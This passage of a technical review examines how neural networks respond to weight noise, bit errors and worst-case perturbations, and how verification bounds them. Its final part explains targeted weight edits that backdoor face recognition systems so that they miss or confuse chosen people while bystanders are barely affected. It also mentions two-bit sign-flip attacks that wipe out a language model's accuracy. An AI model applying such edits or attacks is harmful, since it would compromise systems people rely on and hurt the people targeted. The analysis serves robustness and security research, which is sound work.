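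Gan and Isola also scored the noisy copies on seven tasks, four in mathematics and one each in programming, story writing and chemistry. They concluded that the copies are specialists, and that a copy that improves on one task tends to get worse on others. Their summary statistic supports a weaker claim. They ranked the copies on each task and averaged the correlations between the rankings, and this average fell as models grew. A correlation of zero means only that a copy's rank in mathematics does not predict its rank in chemistry, whereas a trade-off would require a negative correlation. The ranks also compare the copies with one another instead of with the original model, so a copy that ranks low in chemistry may still be as accurate there as the original. Even so, someone who picks a noisy copy for its mathematics score cannot assume that its other abilities are intact.

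Gan and Isola selected the 50 noisy copies that scored best on 200 practice problems and combined their answers by vote. For a model with 3 billion weights, the vote reached 86.7% accuracy on GSM8K. Compared with the original model, 12.3% of the test problems were newly solved and 0.7%, about nine problems, were new errors. Another 19.0% were problems the original had already solved, but the checker had rejected its answers because of their format. The low rate of new errors applies to a vote among 50 copies selected for that same task. A single noisy copy, or the same vote on a different task, could do much worse.

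In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues showed that similar gains are possible without changing any weights. They gave each copy a fixed random number for every token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit each time the copy chose its next token. They then selected and voted as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight noise with the same number of copies reached 74.7%. When they repeated the comparison with Gan and Isola's own code and settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six.

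Much of the gain therefore seems to come from producing varied answers, selecting the better copies and voting. Each copy contributes little on its own. On Countdown, the best single noisy copy of OLMo gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in the weights around a trained model. Their largest language model has 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the most improvements at 32 billion.

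Their chemistry results also show that noise can raise accuracy without making a model better at the task, which was to assign reactions to classes. Selected noisy copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model raised accuracy from 6.3% to 24.9%, largely by naming the most common class for 76% of the reactions. Naming that class every time would have scored 31.9%. With OLMo, noise on the logits gave higher accuracy than noise on the weights (42.7% against 39.4%), but lower accuracy when every class counted equally (26.7% against 29.7%).

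Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), offered an explanation for why a noisy copy of a model can improve on a task. They found that adding one vector to each layer's output, the same for every input, improves a model on a task about as much as standard fine-tuning does. They infer that the model already has the ability and the vector only brings it out. A range of vector sizes and directions works, and in their account a noisy copy improves when the noise happens to push the model into that range.

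If so, noise should improve a behaviour more often when the range is wide. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 18 models and 9 behaviours, such as answering in a given language. For each model-behaviour pair, they made and scored 300 noisy copies, then retested the top 20 on new items. In the quarter of pairs with the narrowest ranges, no copy still improved on the original. In the quarter with the widest ranges, at least one copy did in 17% of pairs. This fits their account, but a behaviour that is easy to bring out might have both a wide range and more successful copies for some other reason. On GSM8K, the search succeeded in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only 20% of the selected copies still beat the original on new problems.

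The two explanations are compatible, because a weight change affects the answer through the logits, and a fixed shift in the inner layers is one way to change the logits. Under both explanations, improving on one task is not evidence that answers to other questions stayed the same.

### Random bit errors in language models

Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, while random bit flips change a few weights, some of them enormously. How many flips to expect depends on the hardware. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* gives typical error rates per bit, which we can multiply by the 112 billion bits of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights:

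| Hardware | Error rate per bit | Expected flips in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 to 1 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 11 to 1,120 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,120 to 11,200 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 112,000 to 1.12 million |

Flips in the top exponent bit cause most of the damage. In float16, which has 5 exponent bits, such a flip multiplies nearly any weight between −2 and 2 by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. In bfloat16, which has 8, the factor is $2^{128}$. *Not All Errors Are Equal* ranks number formats by how well language models recover from a flip, with integers first, then float16, float32 and bfloat16.

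This one position may account for nearly all of the average loss. In the earlier experiment with the language model Phi, a flip in the top exponent bit lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 21 points. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points on average, which matches the measured loss for flips at random positions. Those flips affected intermediate results, but flips in stored weights also reduced accuracy only slightly on average. The next table gives accuracy averaged over three models when one random weight bit flips while the model reads the question.

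| Task | No fault | One flipped weight bit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.31% | 74.93% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.71% | 82.05% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.22% | 59.29% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43% | 38.23% |

Across 13 tasks, one flip lowered Phi's average accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%, and two flips in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%.

These averages combine many different faults, because the experiment used new random flips for each question. In a real device, a flipped bit in memory affects every question until someone reloads the weights. Most devices with one flipped bit would therefore perform almost normally and a few would perform very badly, so the average of 1 to 4 points doesn't describe either group.

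Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each input, lost less accuracy than ordinary models. Flipping one weight bit lowered the ARC score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. Only 20–30% of the experts, the separate blocks of weights, were active during these tests, so many flips had no effect. But a flip in a rarely used expert would affect only the inputs that rely on it, so the damage could be concentrated on one kind of question.

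A fault can also crash the program. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the registers that a graphics processor uses for its calculations while it ran six language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any output token changed. One fault per run made 21.7% of runs abnormal, and eight made 85.6% abnormal. The faults seem to act largely independently, since eight independent faults, each with a 21.7% chance of disturbing a run, would disturb 86% of runs.

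In a separate experiment, they flipped one chosen bit position at a time in these 32-bit registers. Flips in bits 0 to 12 crashed 17% of runs on average and silently changed the output in fewer than 1%. Flips in bits 16 to 28 crashed 17–33% of runs and changed the output in about 1% or fewer. Flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, changed the output in 23% of runs for GPT2 and 24% for Llama 3.2. Flipping the adjacent sign bit had far less effect.

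Most of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses and similar bookkeeping errors. Stored weights don't take part in address calculations, so a flipped weight should rarely crash a run this way and is more likely to do nothing or to change the answer without warning. Faults that reached the output of the final layer, which computes the logits, were more likely to change the answer than faults elsewhere in the network. This makes sense because no later layer can absorb the error.

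The kind of wrong answer depends on the error rate. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* tested error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ in the stored weights, using competition mathematics and programming tasks. At the lowest rates, most corrupted answers were fluent text with faulty reasoning, such as a wrong derivation or a contradiction. At intermediate rates, the mathematics models also began to switch languages or stop before finishing, and at high rates they produced meaningless strings of tokens. The programming models changed more abruptly, with mostly faulty logic up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and only meaningless text in corrupted outputs above it. At the error rates of well-protected hardware, users could easily mistake a typical corrupted answer for a normal one.

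## The most damaging change of a given size

The random-noise experiments measure typical damage. Some users instead need to know the lowest accuracy that any weight change within a stated limit could cause. Random draws are a poor way to find it, because the effects of many small changes mostly cancel unless the changes are chosen so that their effects add up.

### Why random changes cancel

Suppose each of $n$ weights can move up or down by at most $e$. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which an input's decision margin changes with weight $i$. If every weight moves by $e$ in a random direction, the shift in the margin has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $e\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. The most damaging change moves every weight by $e$ in the direction that reduces the margin, for a total reduction of $e\sum_i|g_i|$.

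If every rate is 1 or −1, these two quantities are $e\sqrt n$ and $en$. For $e = 0.001$ they are:

| Number of weights | Typical random shift | Aligned shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

In the network with a million weights, a random change overturns the answer on an input with a margin of 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. The aligned change moves the margin 200 times as far as needed to overturn the answer, so an aligned change that moves each weight by just over 0.000005 would be enough.

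More random draws hardly help. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random numbers, limits the chance that a draw reaches a fraction $f$ of the aligned shift to $\exp(-f^2n/2)$. With a million weights, the chance of reaching 1% of it is below $10^{-21}$. The gap between random and aligned shifts is widest when all weights matter equally. If a single weight determined the margin, the two would be the same size.

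This argument concerns one input. To ruin accuracy on a whole test set, one change to the weights has to overturn many margins at once. Large networks have many weights that can be adjusted to do this. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images.

### Compute-in-memory chips

Compute-in-memory chips are analog chips that multiply inputs by weights inside the memory, which saves the energy of moving data. To limit errors in the stored weights, the chip reads each memory cell after writing it and adjusts it until the error is within a tolerance. *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) cites earlier work in which this procedure kept weight deviations below 3% and the average accuracy loss below 0.5%.

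They then looked for the worst accuracy that the remaining deviations allow. For a test set $D$ of inputs $x$ with correct answers $t$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \bigl|\{(x,t)\in D : f(W+\Delta W,\,x)=t\}\bigr| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\Delta W_i|\le 0.03.$$

Yan and colleagues looked for the weight change that leaves the fewest correct answers when no weight moves by more than 0.03. Their formulas suggest that 0.03 is a fraction of the largest weight the cells can store. The number of correct answers changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a quantity based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, which gradient descent can optimize. For comparison, they simulated 100,000 random chips per network.

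| Network and images | Accuracy before | Lowest of 100,000 random chips | Lowest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (digits) | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

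The third column gives the result for the worst random chip, so the average random chip did even better. The search was also much faster than the random simulations. For VGG-16, it took under three days, compared with 218 days.

A search can miss more damaging changes, so the true worst-case accuracy is at or below the figures in the last column. An older search method lowered the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy only to 10%, the level expected from guessing. However, Yan and colleagues searched for weight changes and measured their effect on the same test set, so the same changes might do somewhat less damage on new images.

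In the damaged LeNet, most weights had either moved to the limit or not moved at all. The network classified almost every digit as a 1, but most real 1s as a 2 or a 3. Its average confidence was 90% when it was wrong and 47% when it was right, so a user who relied on confidence scores would have had no warning.

A tighter tolerance helps, but it makes writing the weights much slower. To keep the worst-case accuracy loss within 5 points, the tolerance had to fall from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy stayed below 20% even with a tolerance of 0.001.

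In the experiments described earlier, training with random noise worked well against random noise, but it gave much less protection against worst-case weight changes. It raised ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 33%, and training against worst-case changes raised it to 35%. Only LeNet recovered almost fully, to 98%, and only when trained against worst-case changes.

### Random sampling against targeted search

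*Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, October 2026) makes a similar comparison for hardware that computes with light. It simulates networks that predict the solutions of physics equations, such as those for fluid flow. Lenses and programmable masks do part of the computation that ordinary weights would otherwise do. Thirty-two physical settings, such as the alignment of each mask and the blur between its pixels, can vary within a tolerance, and most of them alter the weights that the light effectively applies.

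They trained 120 models on four tasks and, for each model, searched for the device within tolerance that caused the largest error. They chose each device using 64 examples and measured its error on different ones, to avoid fitting the search to the test.

| Random devices tested | Models | Error of searched device, relative to worst random device |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 1.08–3.10 times |
| 1,000 | 120 | 1.06–2.71 times |
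| 16,256 (as many evaluations as the search used) | 24 | 1.21–2.26 times |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.45–2.12 times |

These gaps are far smaller than those for compute-in-memory chips, as expected with 32 adjustable numbers instead of millions. If 32 settings had equal, additive effects, the worst allowed shift would be about 3 times the largest in 1,000 uniform random draws. For 11 million weights, the worst shift would be more than 1,000 times the largest in 100,000 draws. This comparison is only a rough guide, because linear estimates of the error proved unreliable in these models.

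Random testing bounds how common bad devices are, but not how large the error of a rare device can be. None of the 1,000 random devices was as bad as the one found by search, so the chance of drawing a device that bad is at most 0.37%, at 95% confidence. For 11 models of a heat exchanger, none of the 1,000 random devices got the average pressure wrong by more than 1%, but the device found by search did.

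Averages can also make loose tolerances look safe. When Roy and colleagues widened every tolerance eightfold, the average error rose by 4% to 75%, while the error of the worst device found by search grew by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1.

In six models examined closely, the worst device had almost perfect mask alignment and the least blur the tolerance allowed, although its contrast was poor. The models had trained on devices with varying blur and misalignment and may have come to depend on both. Testing only the blurriest and most misaligned devices would have missed these failures.

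### A few flipped signs

A few larger weight changes can do as much damage as many slight ones if a network depends heavily on a few weights. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* tests this by flipping sign bits, which turns a weight $w$ into $-w$. Two chosen flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Two flips also reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to zero.

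Random sign flips usually do very little. In tests of 48 image classifiers, many of the architectures did not consistently lose accuracy even after 100,000 random flips. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so 100,000 random flips would include a particular pair of weights only about once in 65,000 trials. Many random tests can therefore make a network appear to tolerate sign flips when two specific flips would destroy its accuracy. Because the vulnerability is concentrated in a few weights, protecting a small fraction of the sign bits makes a network much more resilient.

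Unintended bit flips can also land on sensitive bits. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ROBBIN* that attacks on chosen bits in a memory chip also flip other bits, which reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs unpredictably. The pattern of extra flips differs from chip to chip. Accuracy on ordinary inputs calculated for the intended flips alone may therefore be wrong on real hardware, and a figure measured on one chip may not hold for another.

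### Proving that no answer can change

A search can find a damaging change, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. That proof has to cover every allowed change at once. The simplest method replaces each weight with an interval and computes the range of values each unit can take.

Suppose the first layer's weights can each move by at most $e$ and the input $x$ is fixed. A unit that computed $\sum_j w_jx_j$ can now take any value in

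$$\sum_j w_jx_j \;\pm\; e\sum_j|x_j|.$$

The range is exact because each weight can move to its limit independently of the others. The same formula applies to the last layer if the feature vector stays fixed. In the toy classifier, the first photo has features (2, 1), a cat logit of 3.5 and a dog logit of 3.2, so each logit can move by up to $3e$. If $e = 0.04$, the cat logit is at least 3.38 and the dog logit is at most 3.32. The fox logit is far lower, so no allowed change alters the answer. If $e = 0.06$, the cat and dog ranges overlap, and some allowed change alters the answer.

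In a deeper network, we pass the ranges through each nonlinear function and each later layer, then check whether the lowest possible logit of the correct class is still above the highest possible logit of every other class. This takes little computation. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that it takes two passes through the network when the intervals are on the inputs instead of the weights.

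But the ranges quickly become too wide because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy an earlier unit whose value lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) also work with input intervals. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, they accept that such bounds can be quite weak for general networks, and train networks specifically to make the bounds tight.

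More precise methods track the connections. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes each layer's possible outputs as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, one for each independent weight change. In the example above, both units would depend on the same unknown, and the subtraction would correctly give zero. The result is exact at the first altered layer. After that, the tool encloses the effect of each nonlinear function in a slightly larger set that is easier to compute with.

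If this enlarged set contains no output in which the network chooses a wrong class, no allowed weight change can cause an error. If it does contain one, the tool returns "unknown". This result doesn't show that a weight change would cause an error, because the approximation may have added the wrong output to the set.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the tool on a digit classifier with five hidden layers and about 1.6 million weights, altering one layer at a time. When the fourth layer's weights could change by up to 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, the tool proved 69 of 100 images safe and could not settle the other 31. An earlier method proved 13 safe.

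The first layer has 802,816 weights, compared with 65,536 in the fourth. Giving each weight in the first layer its own unknown makes the calculation much slower, so NNV3's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* recommends concentrating on later, smaller layers or on selected weights. The tool can handle changes to several layers at once, but it proves fewer images safe because unknowns from different layers multiply and it has to approximate their products. These proofs therefore cover much smaller changes than the search on ResNet-18, in which all 11 million weights could move by 0.03.

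Proofs become much easier when a few factors determine all the weights. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied analog circuits in which two manufacturing parameters explain most of the variation, and they used a third unknown to cover the rest. For a small convolutional network that reads digits, their method took 3.4 seconds per input, while 1,000 circuit simulations took more than 23 hours. They report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answer is provably correct for every allowed variation. The next table gives the ranges in standard deviations of the manufacturing parameters.

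| Network | Without variation | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |

A real chip may be more accurate than the 27% verified at three standard deviations. Some answers that weren't proved safe may still be safe. Even when the proofs are exact, verified accuracy is pessimistic because it assumes the worst chip for each input separately. For example, if one answer fails only when a certain weight rises and another fails only when that weight falls, verified accuracy on the pair is zero, but every actual chip gets at least one of them right.

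The worst-case accuracy of a single chip therefore lies between the verified accuracy and the lowest accuracy that a search has found. These two limits can be very far apart. Roy, Yoo and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error for two of their light-based models. With tolerances at 0.5% of their normal width, the bound was at most 1.09 times the largest error they had found. At full width, it was at least 600 million times as large, which made it useless.

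### When the worst case is the right question

The worst case matters most when an attacker chooses the weight change, because they have no reason to pick a typical one. It is also the right thing to measure when a manufacturer promises that every device within tolerance will work, or when one failure could kill people.

The most damaging change of a given size is too pessimistic a forecast for independent random noise, because in a large network it requires millions of small errors to line up, which independent errors will practically never do. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that the extreme cases may be exceedingly rare and propose a percentile instead, such as the accuracy that only the worst 1% of chips fall below. Random testing can estimate this. If more than 1% of chips fall below some accuracy, the chance that none of 299 random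 chips does is less than 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of chips fall below the lowest accuracy found among 299 random chips.

But hardware errors are often not independent. Yan and colleagues note that fabrication defects produce correlated errors across a chip, although they treat errors as independent in their own model. Even a weak correlation can undo much of the cancellation. In the example with a million weights, suppose every weight raises the margin at the same rate and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01. The typical random shift then rises from 1 to about 100, a tenth of the worst case. If half the weights instead raised the margin and half lowered it, a shared error would largely cancel. A random test is therefore reliable only if it accurately models how errors vary together.

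Once the weights are written to a chip, its errors are mostly fixed, so testing that chip directly avoids having to choose between average-case and worst-case estimates. Yan and colleagues suggest screening every chip intended for safety-critical use instead of testing a random sample. The screening has to measure accuracy for individual classes and people as well as overall.

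## Changes aimed at chosen faces

The searches described so far were meant to ruin a network's overall accuracy. An attacker may instead want a face recognition system to make mistakes about one or two people and treat everyone else as before. The off-target inputs are then images of everyone else, whom this section calls bystanders. The attacker has a reason to preserve accuracy on bystanders, because a visible drop would reveal that something is wrong.

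### Random changes, selected for one impostor

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, looked for such changes by trial and error. They wanted a system to accept one person, the impostor, as a particular enrolled user. Their system used ResNet-50 and images of 500 people. For each person, it stored the average feature vector of 100 images. It accepted a new image if the cosine similarity between its feature vector and the stored average was above a threshold. Its accuracy before any change was 88.7%.

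They picked a random 1% of the weights in the network's first layer, added random numbers to them, and tested the altered network on about 10,000 images. After several attempts, they kept the version that accepted the impostor most often, provided that accuracy on all other inputs had fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points. They then repeated the process on that version with another random 1% of the layer's weights. Changing more weights at once disturbed the network too much, and changing fewer had too little effect.

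They tried 150 pairs of impostor and enrolled user, with 300 to 400 attempts for each. For 38% of the pairs, they found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time and stayed within the 1.5-point limit. For 15% of the pairs, the network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time, and a few networks reached 75%.

Each attempt was random noise, but selecting among the attempts produced a targeted change. Picking a noisy copy of a language model for its mathematics score works on the same principle and has the same weakness. Dumford and Scheirer appear to have measured success and accuracy on the images they used for the selection, so success might be lower and damage greater on new images.

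The 1.5-point limit applies only to average accuracy. It allows about 150 additional errors among 10,000 images, which could include every image of several people. Dumford and Scheirer report a single accuracy figure for other inputs, combining enrolled users, whom the system should accept, with other impostors, whom it should reject.

### Removing one direction

Zehavi and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation. They change only the last layer, which in FaceNet outputs the feature vector. Their edit removes one direction from the space of feature vectors. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edit turns every image's feature vector $h$ into

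$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r.$$

This is another rank-one change, so the size of each image's shift depends on the overlap between its vector and $r$.

To stop the system from recognising a person, they choose $r$ as the average direction of that person's images. Suppose these images sit in a small cluster around the north pole of a globe, so $r$ points to the pole, and we flatten the globe onto the plane of the equator. Two images close to the pole but on opposite sides of it point in almost the same direction from the globe's centre before the flattening, and in opposite directions after it. The system compares only directions, so it now treats them as different people. With 512 features, two such images usually end up close to a right angle apart. Clusters near the equator hardly change.

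To make the system confuse two people, Zehavi and colleagues choose $r$ as the difference between the two people's average directions. Removing this difference moves both averages to the same point, but it also spreads out each person's images. If the two averages start at right angles, the squared distance between two images of the same person roughly doubles, so some pairs still fail to match. They compensate by stretching the space along the merged direction. A stronger stretch makes the confusion more reliable but distorts everyone else's feature vectors more.

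### The effect on bystanders

Take two images of a bystander and scale their feature vectors $u$ and $v$ to length 1, which doesn't affect the angle between them. Let $s$ be the cosine between the two images, and suppose each has cosine $c$ with the removed direction. After the edit, their dot product is

$$(u-cr)\cdot(v-cr) = s-c^2-c^2+c^2 = s-c^2,$$

and each vector has squared length $1-c^2$. The new cosine is therefore

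$$s'=\frac{s-c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

For two images that started with a cosine of 0.8, the result depends strongly on the overlap:

| Cosine with the removed direction | Cosine between the images after the edit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7995 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 |

An overlap of 0.9 is typical of the targeted person, whose images lie close to the removed direction. A bystander with an overlap of 0.05 is practically unaffected. At an overlap of 0.6, a person's images move noticeably apart, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still match them.

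We can rewrite the formula as $1-s'=(1-s)/(1-c^2)$. The edit multiplies the gap between the cosine and 1 by $1/(1-c^2)$, so pairs already close to the threshold fail first. With a threshold of 0.5, a pair with a cosine of 0.8 fails only if the overlap is above 0.77, while a pair at 0.6 fails above 0.45 and one at 0.52 fails above 0.20. The last pair could be two photos of the same person taken years apart or in poor light.

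If feature vectors pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, the edit would affect almost nobody but its target. The average of $c^2$ would be 1/512, so a bystander's overlap would typically be about 0.044, and the chance of it being above 0.3 would be less than one in ten billion.

The feature vectors of real faces are not spread out at random. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro et al., 2025) found that visible attributes such as hair colour influence where a face lands in feature space, although training uses only people's identities as labels. *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* (Bowditch, Paterson et al., 2025) found that the feature vectors of several leading systems lie approximately in a space with fewer dimensions than the vectors have entries. Overlaps tend to be larger in fewer dimensions.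 For example, if the vectors pointed in random directions in only 50 dimensions, about 3% of bystanders would have an overlap above 0.3. If attributes matter as well, these bystanders would tend to share attributes with the target.

The damage is limited when the removed direction is one person's average. Suppose the match threshold is 0.5 and the target's own images have an average cosine of 0.8 with one another. A bystander whom the system reliably tells apart from the target then has an overlap of at most about 0.56 with the removed direction. For two photos of that bystander, the edit multiplies the gap between their cosine and 1 by at most 1.45, so only pairs with an original cosine below 0.66 can fall below the threshold. The people most at risk are therefore those who resemble the target and whose own photos already match poorly.

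The edit can also bring images of different people closer together. If two images have different cosines $a$ and $b$ with the removed direction, the new cosine is

$$s'=\frac{s-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

Suppose images of two people have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and their overlaps with the removed direction are 0.6 and −0.2. Removing that direction raises their similarity to 0.66, because much of the difference between them lies along it. At a threshold of 0.5, this produces a false match. Zehavi and colleagues also describe this effect, but argue that it is negligible for randomly placed vectors, whose overlaps are all close to zero.

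Merging two people can also cause false matches for a bystander who partly resembles both. Suppose the two people's average directions are at right angles, and the bystander's image has a cosine of 0.45 with one and 0.35 with the other. Neither is a match at a threshold of 0.5. After the merge and a stretch by $\sqrt2$, the factor expected when the averages are at right angles, the image has a cosine of 0.70 with the merged direction, so the system could accept the bystander as either person. A bystander with a cosine of 0.45 to only one of the two keeps that cosine, but now has the same cosine with the other. The published figures leave out pairs of a targeted person and somebody else, so they wouldn't include these false matches.

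### Measured effects of a single edit

Zehavi and colleagues tested their edits on two versions of FaceNet, each trained on a different collection of faces. They measured benign accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and on SLLFW, a harder version whose mismatched pairs show people who look alike. The next table gives averages over 100 edits, each aimed at randomly chosen people.

| Edit | Training images | Test | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
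|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person scattered | VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% → 99.32% | 97.41% |
| One person scattered | CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% → 98.33% | 97.67% |
| One person scattered | VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% → 94.69% | 99.48% |
| One person scattered | CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% → 92.68% | 99.53% |
| Two people merged | VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% → 99.30% | 94.82% |
| Two people merged | CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% → 98.33% | 89.73% |
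| Two people merged | VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% → 94.66% | 77.48% |
| Two people merged | CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% → 92.74% | 67.52% |

For the more accurate version of FaceNet, benign accuracy fell four to five times as much on SLLFW, the harder test, as on LFW. This is consistent with thin margins, since look-alikes produce more pairs close to the threshold. The other version doesn't clearly show this pattern. Its accuracy rose slightly on LFW, and it fell by only 0.01 points on SLLFW after a merge.

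Accuracy could rise slightly because removing a direction tends to widen angles, which makes different people easier to tell apart but the same person harder to recognise. The published accuracy combines matched and mismatched pairs, so it could stay level while false non-matches rose and false matches fell.

The attack success rates depend on the threshold. The mismatched pairs in SLLFW are more alike, so the best threshold for that test is stricter. A stricter threshold rejects more pairs, which makes it easier to stop the system from recognising someone and harder to make it confuse two people.

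Zehavi and colleagues also edited FaceNet to scatter each of ten celebrities in separate experiments. They chose the people with the most photos in their collection, expecting them to be easy to recognise and so hard to hide. The success rate was still between 97.02% and 98.31%. The effect on other people varied somewhat with the target, with benign accuracy on LFW ranging from 99.25% for Adriana Lima to 99.38% for Logan Lerman.

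Merging worked on people who look nothing alike, so how different two people look is a poor guide to how hard they are to merge. FaceNet matched images of Morgan Freeman with images of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time after an edit that left benign accuracy at 99.33%. Three other dissimilar pairs had success rates above 98%, compared with an average of 94.82% for random pairs.

Zehavi and colleagues compare their 94.82% with an average of about 37% for Dumford and Scheirer's method. The gap may be wider, because the 37% seems to cover only the pairs for which Dumford and Scheirer's search passed the 15% mark. But the two systems also differed in accuracy before the edit and in how they compared images.

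### What the benign accuracy averaged over

The benign accuracy of 99.32% is an average over 100 edited networks, each tested on only a tenth of the pairs in LFW. The test has ten parts, each with 300 matched and 300 mismatched pairs. For each part, Zehavi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the other nine. They made ten edits per part and tested each edited network on that part's 600 pairs.

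The average covers 60,000 decisions, so a fall of 0.03 points is about 18 more wrong decisions, or fewer than one for every five edited networks. This is a net figure, so the number of new errors may have been higher.

Zehavi and colleagues do not report separate results for individual bystanders, for demographic groups or for the most harmful of the 100 edits, so serious harm to a few people could be missed in the average.

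Two details of the experiment add some uncertainty. First, it is unclear from the description of the tests whether the researchers chose the threshold before or after each edit. If they chose it afterwards, a slightly looser threshold could have hidden part of the damage by compensating for a general widening of angles. An operator who kept the old threshold would then see lower accuracy. Second, the researchers excluded people who appear in LFW from the targets only when they chose targets at random, so a few of the supposedly benign pairs in the celebrity experiments may have shown a target.

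Zehavi and colleagues also chose the threshold for overall accuracy, not to meet the limits on false matches used at borders and in identity checks. With a stricter threshold, a smaller drop in similarity between two images of a bystander is enough to cause a false non-match, so the same edit could cause more of these errors in practice.

### Several edits to the same network

Attackers may edit a network more than once, and each edit removes another direction. Zehavi and colleagues applied the edits for all ten celebrities to one copy of FaceNet. Benign accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, so the error rate rose by about three quarters, from 0.65% to 1.13%. The attack success rate for each celebrity stayed above 96%.

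When the ten edits were made separately, the changes in benign accuracy added up to a fall of only 0.28 points, less than the fall from the combined edit. Merging showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Four merges in one network lowered benign accuracy by 0.37 points, to 98.98%, while the falls from the same merges made separately totaled 0.29 points.

Zehavi and colleagues explain that damage accumulates because removing several directions also removes every combination of them. A bystander can therefore lose a large part of their feature vector without being close to any single target. Each new edit acts on the space left by the previous ones, so the removed directions stay at right angles to one another. The formula for $s'$ still holds if we replace $c^2$ with the sum of the squared overlaps, assuming the bystander's two images have the same overlap with each direction.

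The next table tracks a pair of images with an original cosine of 0.8. One bystander has an overlap of 0.25 with every removed direction. The other has an overlap of 0.044, which is typical of random vectors in 512 dimensions.

| Directions removed | Cosine, overlap of 0.25 with each | Cosine, overlap of 0.044 with each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.709 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.467 | 0.796 |

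No single edit comes close to breaking the match for the more exposed bystander, but ten edits together push the pair's cosine below a threshold of 0.5. A tester who checked each edit separately would therefore have approved all ten. The first five edits lower the cosine by 0.09, and the next five lower it by another 0.24.

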